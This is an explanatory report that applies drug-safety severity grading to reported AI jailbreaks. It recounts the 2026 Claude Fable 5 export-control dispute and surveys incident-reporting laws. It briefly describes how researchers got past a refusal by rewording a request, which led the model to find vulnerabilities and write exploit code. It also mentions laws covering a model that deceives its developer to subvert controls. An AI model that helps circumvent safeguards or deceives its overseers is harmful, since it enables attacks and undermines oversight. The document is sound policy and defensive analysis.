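# Judging the severity of a reported AI safeguard bypass when developer and regulator disagree

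## Safeguards, bypasses and the vocabulary of drug safety

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting past an AI model's protections to obtain behaviour its developer meant to block. Outside researchers, customers and government testers look for bypasses and report many of them. The right response depends on how dangerous the bypass is, and developers and governments can disagree sharply about that. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, over a reported bypass that Anthropic considered minor, and the model went offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the industry has no consensus on how to describe the severity of a bypass objectively.

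Medicine has dealt with this kind of problem for longer. When a doctor reports that a patient fell ill after taking a drug, the manufacturer and the regulator have to decide from one incomplete case whether the drug was to blame and how much it matters. Drug regulators use fixed terms and rules for that decision. Applying them to AI bypasses is only a proposal so far.

### Layers of defence and ways past them

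A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term for technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Limits on who may use the model and monitoring after the fact also count as safeguards.

Developers combine several of these safeguards. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a company's network. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, but if it answers anyway, a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks the conversation as it runs) may block the answer. The developer may also limit the most sensitive functions to vetted customers. If the answer still gets through, a later review of stored conversations may find it, and the developer can close the account. Anthropic lists all four layers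 for Fable 5 and, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, keeps customer data for 30 days to study and counter bypasses.

Layering safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. No layer is reliable alone, but an attacker has to get past all of them unnoticed. A report can therefore be accurate but incomplete. It may prove that one request got past a classifier without showing whether monitoring would have caught the same user on the tenth request.

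Developers also block requests that are probably benign, because no classifier separates dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many such requests, and it calls this extra coverage the safety margin. It classes a bypass that reaches only material inside the margin as a minor jailbreak. Bypasses also vary in breadth, from narrow ones that unlock one or a few behaviours to universal ones that work across a wide range of harmful requests. Breadth matters because many attacks take several steps, and a bypass that helps with only one leaves the attacker to do the rest unaided.

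"Universal" has no settled meaning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the word for added text that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Anthropic has used it for techniques that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions within a single domain. A technique that extracted such answers to nearly all questions about cyber offence and none about chemistry would clearly be universal in Anthropic's sense, but it is doubtful that it would be in CNAS's. A bypass report should therefore list the domains the reporter tested.

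People can disagree about whether a bypass took place. When a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published answers from Fable 5 on sensitive topics, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. This definition includes a judgement of severity. It is clearer to call anything that gets past a safeguard a bypass and to judge its severity separately.

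The existence of a bypass is weak evidence of danger, because some bypass is close to inevitable. Computer Weekly reported AISI's finding that every system it had tested was vulnerable to one, although the time its testers needed to find a universal bypass had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. CNAS notes that in January 2026 Anthropic reported a defence that had withstood 1,700 hours of testing without a universal bypass, but that in April AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

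### A hazard before it is a harm

In most bypass reports, a researcher has obtained a forbidden answer and told the developer, and no one has been hurt. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly do so. By those definitions, a newly reported bypass is usually a hazard. It becomes part of an incident once someone uses the output to hurt people, damage property or disrupt infrastructure. The worst bypasses are serious AI hazards, a further category for events that could plausibly lead to outcomes such as death or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

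Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that most policy definitions, including the one in the EU's AI Act, require realised harm, while several public incident databases also include events that could have caused it. They found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries have such systems. A dangerous bypass that nobody has yet exploited can easily fall outside the definitions that trigger official attention.

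### Four judgements about a suspected reaction

Drug safety distinguishes adverse events from adverse reactions. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who has taken a product, whether or not the product caused it. It is an adverse reaction if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the product caused it. A patient who starts a blood-pressure tablet and falls on the stairs the next day has had an adverse event; if the tablet may have made the patient dizzy, the fall is a suspected reaction. These definitions come from international guidelines that regulators and drug companies negotiate, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes them for American use. The current guideline, FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), adds the presumption that an event someone reports unprompted is a suspected reaction, even if the reporter gives no view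 on the cause.

For a bypass, the event is the forbidden output, and the counterpart of a reaction is a forbidden output that the reported technique may well have produced. An event need not be a reaction, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and it may sometimes give the same answer to a plainly worded request.

Assessors then judge each event's seriousness, severity, causality and expectedness. *A pragmatic group sequential, placebo-controlled, randomised trial*, the protocol for a study of a drug for retained placenta, assigns all four judgements to the principal investigator.

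The most important distinction to learn in drug safety is between severity and seriousness. Severity is how intense an event is, while seriousness depends on its outcome: death, a threat to life, hospital admission, lasting disability, a birth defect, or an important medical event that may need treatment to prevent one of these. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) gives the example of a headache, which can be severe enough to send someone to bed for the afternoon without being serious. A heart attack that puts someone in hospital overnight is serious even if it is mild. Seriousness, rather than severity, guides what a company must report to the regulator.

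Causality is the likelihood that the drug caused the event, and assessors usually grade it with words such as "possible" or "probable". A reaction is expected if the product's reference document, normally the label, already lists it. A reaction that a pharmacologist could have predicted is still unexpected if nobody has observed and documented it. A company in doubt should treat the reaction as unexpected. A listed reaction also counts as unexpected if a patient dies of it, unless the label mentions deaths. Reactions that are serious and unexpected go to the regulator on a short deadline.

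Applying these judgements to AI requires two more terms. The baseline is the set of tools, models and information already available to an attacker. Capability gain, or uplift, is what the bypassed model lets the attacker do beyond that baseline. The right-hand column below is a proposal.

| Judgement | Question about a drug | Question about a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Did the event lead to death, hospital admission or another listed outcome? | Could the unlocked behaviour plausibly lead to death, serious injury or serious disruption of critical infrastructure? |
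| Severity | How intense was the event? | How large is the capability gain, across how many tasks, and how easily can others obtain and use it? |
| Causality | Did the drug produce the event? | Did the technique produce the behaviour, or would the model have behaved that way without it? |
| Expectedness | Does the label already list this reaction, in this form and at this severity? | Does the developer's published safety document already describe this bypass, at this breadth and severity? |

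Distinguishing the first two rows may resolve some disputes. A regulator who calls a bypass dangerous may mean that it relates to attacks on power grids, while a developer who calls it minor may mean that free tools already provide the same help. Both can be right, in which case the finding is serious but its severity is low.

A general admission that models are vulnerable should not make a particular bypass expected. Anthropic stated when it released Fable 5 that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses, and a developer could argue that such a warning makes any later bypass expected. Drug safety has a rule for a similar case. Under FDA guidance, a reaction that the label attributes to a whole class of drugs does not automatically count as expected for one product in the class.

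### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Drug safety and AI safeguard assessment look most alike when a report first arrives. The assessor has one account from one source and often cannot wait for a second. Under FDA guidance, a report is acceptable if it identifies a patient, a suspect product, a reporter and an event, with the rest left to follow-up. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly borrows from epidemic surveillance because data on AI incidents are noisy and incomplete, but decisions cannot wait for perfect data. It studies trends across many incidents, so it supports acting under uncertainty in general but not any particular way of grading a single case.

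Both fields also rely on companies to assess products they profit from. Drug law addresses this conflict of interest in *Annex III Safety Reporting*, part of the EU's regulation on clinical trials, which bars a trial's sponsor from downgrading the investigator's view of causality. If the sponsor disagrees, both opinions must accompany the report. The retained-placenta protocol has a similar rule within the research team. The chief investigator may upgrade an event but may not downgrade one that an investigator has judged serious. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favoured adverse event reporting for AI partly because other fields already run such systems, but they also cited evidence that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with vaccine reactions.

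Other parts of the drug-safety vocabulary apply poorly to AI bypasses. A drug reaction involves no opponent, whereas a bypass may interest people who read published research, adapt the technique after a fix and share it. Although publishing a drug's side effects protects patients, careless disclosure of a working bypass can help attackers and so make the bypass more severe.

Drug safety also judges seriousness by what has already happened. The FDA defines a life-threatening event as one in which the patient was at risk of death at the time, and expressly excludes events that might have caused death had they been more severe. Almost no bypass would be serious by that test, so the table uses the OECD's "could plausibly lead to" instead. A bypass demonstrated by a researcher is more like a major finding from an animal study, such as evidence that a drug causes cancer, than like harm to a patient.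 The same 1995 guideline lists such findings among the things that may need rapid communication to regulators.

The baseline for judging a bypass also changes over time. A moderate heart attack this year would still be moderate next year, but capability gain shrinks as other tools catch up. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. If a bypass had led a model to find the flaw then, when by assumption no other tool could, it would have scored as severe. The same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour is the same. A grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

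### Who gains from which grade

The reporter, meaning the person or organisation that found the bypass, has a reason to overstate its severity, because a high grade brings recognition and, where the developer pays, a bounty. Reporters also have reasons to keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that probing for harmful answers breaches developers' usage policies, and that most reporting schemes require broad confidentiality agreements.

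A high severity grade threatens the developer's reputation, sales and sometimes its permission to offer the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers, who mostly grade reports themselves against unpublished criteria, have an incentive to understate severity, and that fear of lawsuits adds to it because a written record of a risk can help a future plaintiff. They write from the perspective of people who report bypasses, and Barton-Cooper once sent SpaceXAI a universal bypass and received only an automated reply, but the incentive is clear without relying on their experience. Developers also have a reason not to understate severity, because an attacker might use a bypass they had dismissed.

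A regulator probably tends to rate severity high. If it rates a bypass low and people come to harm, it will clearly be blamed, while the burden of excessive caution falls mostly on the developer and its users. Anthropic argued, while under the government's order, that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry if governments applied the standard to everyone. The company had an interest in making that argument, but a regulator that suspends models over findings that turn out to be trivial will also find it harder to defend its next warning.

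The review panel is a group of assessors, independent of the other three parties, who rule on a disputed grade. Ideally its members gain nothing from either result, but they need funding and access to models. A panel that depends on developers for both may drift towards low grades, and one that a government appoints may drift towards high grades. Bommasani and colleagues value outside evaluators for their freedom from commercial and contractual ties to developers. That standard is hard to meet in a small field. For example, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tests models before release for many of the companies it might have to judge.

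Under the proposed procedure, an assessor first quickly judges seriousness and expectedness, because these determine whether the report must go to a regulator and how soon. The assessor then checks the report and tries to reproduce the bypass. Next, the assessor judges causality before severity, since there is no point in grading a behaviour that the technique did not cause. If the developer and regulator still disagree, a provisional grade applies until the review panel rules.

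## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

No such procedure existed in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a bypass of Claude Fable 5. They settled the matter over 18 days through phone calls, an export-control order and private negotiation. Much of the public record comes from Anthropic's statements and from anonymous press sources on both sides, and these accounts conflict on several important points.

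### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the company relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the dangerous part of that ability from ordinary users.

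Before the launch, testers from the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. Anthropic reported that none found a universal bypass, but the testers did find weaknesses. CNAS, citing Anthropic's published documentation for the model, notes that AISI developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days.

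Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the week of its release. They got past a safeguard and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

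The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

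Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both grounds concern the technology and who might obtain it, so Commerce could act without judging how severe the bypass was. The firm also found the order legally novel, since Commerce had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

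### The administration's case

The next day, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, posted the government's position on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. He argued that it is hard to call a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon anything but serious.

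Anthropic's own warnings strengthened this argument. The company had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so the case for offering Fable 5 to the public depended on its safeguards, and someone had bypassed one of them within days. Amazon's report was also credible because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On that view, a similar bypass of a weaker model would matter less. The officials could have added that a demonstration shows only the minimum a technique can unlock, and that by June 12 nobody had had much time to test whether this one could unlock more.

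Officials also distrusted Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that they had threatened it with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without any such threat. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's opening position on Amazon's report was that "this is not a real issue". Another told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, the order was partly a response to how Anthropic handled the report rather than to how severe the bypass was.

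### Anthropic's case

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described the finding as a potential narrow, non-universal bypass. It had reviewed a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them without a bypass. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn, while people who defend software lost a useful tool. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts.

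Anthropic said in its statement that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence, but also that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Both can be true if the report came from Amazon, in which case "verbal evidence" describes what the government supplied and Anthropic knew a good deal more. The statement also mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledged the exploit code in its June 30 announcement. Working exploit code is a step closer to an attack than a list of flaws, so Anthropic should have mentioned it in the first account, even if it thought the step was small.

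Anthropic had shown the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Moussouris wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, that the researchers had used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems, and the researchers then got their results with a different request and several manual steps. Her account is much less alarming than the press reports Mayer Brown cites, in which the bypass gave access to capabilities such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities.

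The finding was a bypass in the sense used here, because the safeguard blocked a request and the researchers then obtained much of what it was meant to block. Moussouris denied that it was a bypass, arguing that defenders need to ask for exactly this kind of help. Her objection is better understood as a claim that the bypass was harmless, or that Anthropic had put the boundary in the wrong place. On June 30, Anthropic took roughly the view that it was harmless, calling the finding a borderline case that reached only routine defensive work.

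Other security experts supported the company in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. Nearly 150 had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the results, naming GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, but Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued these models, but the number of signatures adds little to the evidence about the bypass.

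### Where the accounts conflict

Most accounts agree that Amazon alerted the government, but they differ on whether it acted alone. Axios reported calls from at least five other companies on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. That would have been far worse than the finding Moussouris read about. No published evidence supports this claim, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential bypass.

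It is also unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which is hard to reconcile with a chance remark on an unrelated call. Nolan also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Use by a hostile group would have made the case much more severe, moving it from a hazard towards an incident.

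The sharpest conflict is over what the government asked Anthropic to do. Sacks says that Amodei could either fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Sources close to Anthropic say that the company received a demand to remove the model within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat, and that it never refused to fix anything. The accounts also differ on timing. Officials described hours of talks that began early on Friday and called the controls a last resort, whereas the Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Anthropic clearly kept Fable 5 online until the letter came, but the public record does not show whether it rejected a reasonable request for a fix or only declined to recall a product before seeing the evidence.

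Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company made the weaker claim to Axios that officials knew of the planned release and did not object. Amazon found the weakness only after the launch, so neither claim would mean that the government had approved it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own assessment of how dangerous it would be to let the model spread. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce body that tests AI models. He also said that other agencies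 had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. His testimony does not show what CAISI had concluded by June 12, or whether it had examined Amazon's report by then.

### The demand for a model nobody could bypass

During the first week of talks, officials insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that no one could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Many AI security experts answered that every current model can be bypassed in some way and that no technical fix is known. CNAS explains that models learn from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, so the line they draw is only approximate. Better examples make it more accurate, but some requests will always fall on the wrong side. Developers can make those requests rarer and harder to find.

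The behaviour in Amazon's report was help with repairing software, and Moussouris also argued that any fix would make the model worse at that work. A developer could meet the demand only by blocking nearly everything related to security or by not releasing the model. Even some people close to the administration seem to have doubted that perfection was the real condition. One source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be for Anthropic to change its attitude.

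The talks had reached an impasse by June 16 but later resumed. The eventual terms did not require Fable 5's safeguards to be impossible to bypass.

### Restoration and the test results

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the Amazon technique did not weaken the limit on who could use it.

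Anthropic published its test results on June 30. It had checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report:

| Output in the Amazon report | Models that Anthropic named as able to match it |
|---|---|
| Identifying the vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among "many less capable models" |
| Demonstrating an exploit for one vulnerability | Every model tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

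Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, so its success with the exploit suggests that this part of the report showed no capability gain. The evidence on finding the vulnerabilities is slightly weaker, because Anthropic did not claim that every model could find them. Anthropic also ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Its announcement gave no success rates or numbers of attempts, which matter because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries is less useful than one that finds it every time. The main limitation is that the tests compared only the outputs in Amazon's report. They cannot show what a skilled attacker might have obtained by applying the same technique to harder targets, although Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

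Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. It stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest, the company said, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier recognises a known kind of request but leaves the model's underlying ability intact, so it offers no protection against undiscovered techniques.

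Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had just named it among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the fix did very little to limit attackers. It restored a cautious boundary that Anthropic had chosen and gave the government a concrete change to approve, but programmers had to deal with the false alarms.

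According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment included the old ones, it is hard to reconcile with the order from CAISI's own department, although strong safeguards can still have a gap. CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment, so its view is known only through the company it was assessing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop making its model evaluations public.

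Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses.

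Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had represented an Anthropic customer that sued over the order, so it was not neutral, but the gaps it identified are real. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that the customer dropped its case after the controls ended, so the suit never tested whether Commerce had the authority to act as it did.

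### Questions with no agreed method

The two sides reached a settlement without agreeing how severe the bypass had been. They had no common method for answering five questions:

- What evidence must a report contain, and who must see it before anyone acts? Anthropic had a written report, but the government had described its own concern only verbally.
- What is the baseline? Anthropic compared the outputs with those of other public models, while officials were thinking of everything Mythos could do.
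- What grade should the bypass receive? Sacks called it serious and Anthropic called it minor, and they had no scale in common.
- What should happen to the model in the meantime? Limiting access to vetted users was possible, but the government approved it only after two weeks, and only for Mythos 5.
- Who should referee? Commerce imposed the order and lifted it, and the only official testers who reviewed the repair were its own.

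## When a bypass must be reported, and to whom

The Treasury Secretary learned of Amazon's finding about Fable 5 because Amazon's chief executive had mentioned it on a call about something else. None of the main AI reporting rules would have required anyone to report it to a government, since almost all apply only after harm has occurred. Drug regulators also have to decide which reports they need within days, and for clinical trials they use three conditions.

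### The rule for drug trials

A company running a clinical trial must quickly report any adverse event that is serious and unexpected if there is reason to suspect the drug caused it. For a fatal or life-threatening reaction, the 1995 FDA guideline allows seven calendar days from when the company knows the case qualifies, and eight more for a fuller report. The limit for any other serious, unexpected reaction is 15 days. The company must meet these deadlines even if much of the information is still missing.

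Each condition excludes a different kind of report. Seriousness excludes events with minor consequences, even if the events were intense. Suspicion excludes events that the drug probably did not cause, such as a cancer patient's death from the cancer. Expectedness excludes reactions that the company has already documented. An urgent report requires all three conditions, and *Pharmacovigilance for clinical trials in India* notes that in 2010 the FDA advised companies not to send one if any condition is unmet. A regulator who receives urgent reports about every event has trouble finding the important ones.

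In the United States, a company needs positive evidence to suspect that a drug caused an event. The trade publication Pharma Now lists three kinds that the FDA accepts. A single case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as with Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. One or more cases may be enough if the event is otherwise uncommon in the people taking the drug. For common events, the company needs a comparison showing that they happen more often in the treated group. One heart attack in a trial of elderly patients would usually not meet any of these tests.

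FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), the current US rule for trials, requires companies to report some information to the regulator quickly even when no patient has suffered a new reaction. This includes animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, and a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction that the company has already listed. Both provisions are useful for AI, where most bypass reports come from tests.

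### What the AI rules require

The table compares the main AI rules. Sidhu and colleagues set out the legal triggers. The shorter EU deadlines for general-purpose models come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does a harmless bypass qualify? |
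|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | No |
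| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Not an ordinary one |
| Executive Order 14409 | None, because participation is voluntary | None | A federal clearinghouse, for software vulnerabilities | No duty to report |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a duty to report these incidents since August 2, 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the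 Commission's power to enforce that duty began a year later.

The code gives developers two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer need only reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

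A harmless bypass does not trigger that reporting deadline. The code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, yet it mentions near misses only as background data for a report on an incident that did happen. It treats the circumvention of safeguards the same way, as part of the analysis of what went wrong. A developer must therefore explain a bypass after an attack but need not report it beforehand. The law firm Latham & Watkins thought the code left open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. That is a fair complaint about terms such as "serious cybersecurity breach", which the code illustrates without defining. But a researcher's test on their own computer is clearly not such a breach.

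The reporting duty for high-risk systems covers AI in sensitive uses such as remote biometric identification. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), defines a malfunction broadly enough to include a system's failure to perform as its documentation states, even under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A bypass could easily meet that definition. For a report to be required, however, the draft says the malfunction must also be a cause, or a likely cause, of serious harm, which excludes a bypass that nobody has exploited.

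This second EU duty may have little practical effect for now. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules on which systems count as high-risk until December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone the reporting duty itself, but until those rules apply, it is hard to tell which systems it covers. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, confirms that it did not delay the obligations on general-purpose models.

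The amendment also makes some bypass reports legally significant, though it doesn't require anyone to pass them on. From December 2, 2026, the amended Act prohibits AI systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The safeguards must correct observed or reported misuse, so a developer that ignored a credible report of a bypass that produces such material could be offering a banned system.

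California's law comes closer to covering bypasses. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm: tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth can be reportable before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An ordinary bypass does not fit this fourth kind, because a person manipulates the model and the model does not deceive its developer. The same is true under New York's RAISE Act, whose final version adopts California's definition. An earlier version had tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries,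 or a billion dollars in damage.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates two voluntary channels. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, ten days before the government restricted Fable 5. The first channel is a clearinghouse, formed by the Treasury with other departments, where companies and government coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. If a bypassed model found a new flaw in a web browser, the clearinghouse would handle the flaw but not the bypass. The second channel lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other partners. This access could reveal a bypass early, but Amazon found its bypass after the release.

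The order also states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing of new models, but Commerce used its separate export powers against Fable 5. A developer could reasonably conclude that voluntary cooperation offered little protection from a sudden order, which makes a clear reporting duty more attractive to both sides.

### Is a new bypass "expected"?

Seriousness and suspicion carry over to bypasses fairly easily. Expectedness is harder to apply, because developers usually warn that someone will find a bypass in the system card, the safety document they publish with a model. A general warning should not make a particular bypass "expected", just as a warning about a whole class of drugs does not make a reaction to one of them expected.

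Even an entry about the drug itself does not make a reaction expected if the entry is too broad. Under the 1995 guideline, if the company's document lists acute kidney failure, a report of interstitial nephritis, a specific inflammation of the kidney, is still unexpected. If the document lists hepatitis, the first case of fulminant hepatitis, which is sudden and far more dangerous, is also unexpected. By the same reasoning, a system card that describes a bypass for single questions about hacking would not make a bypass for long, multi-step attacks expected, even if both used the same technique.

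In drug trials, the company writes the investigator's brochure, which is used to decide whether a reaction is expected. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but the company can use the brochure to excuse only reactions that people have observed, and it has to describe them to the doctors running the trial. A developer gives up almost nothing by putting a vague warning in a system card, and a public description detailed enough to make a bypass expected might teach attackers how to use it. The system card is therefore the wrong document for deciding which bypasses are expected.

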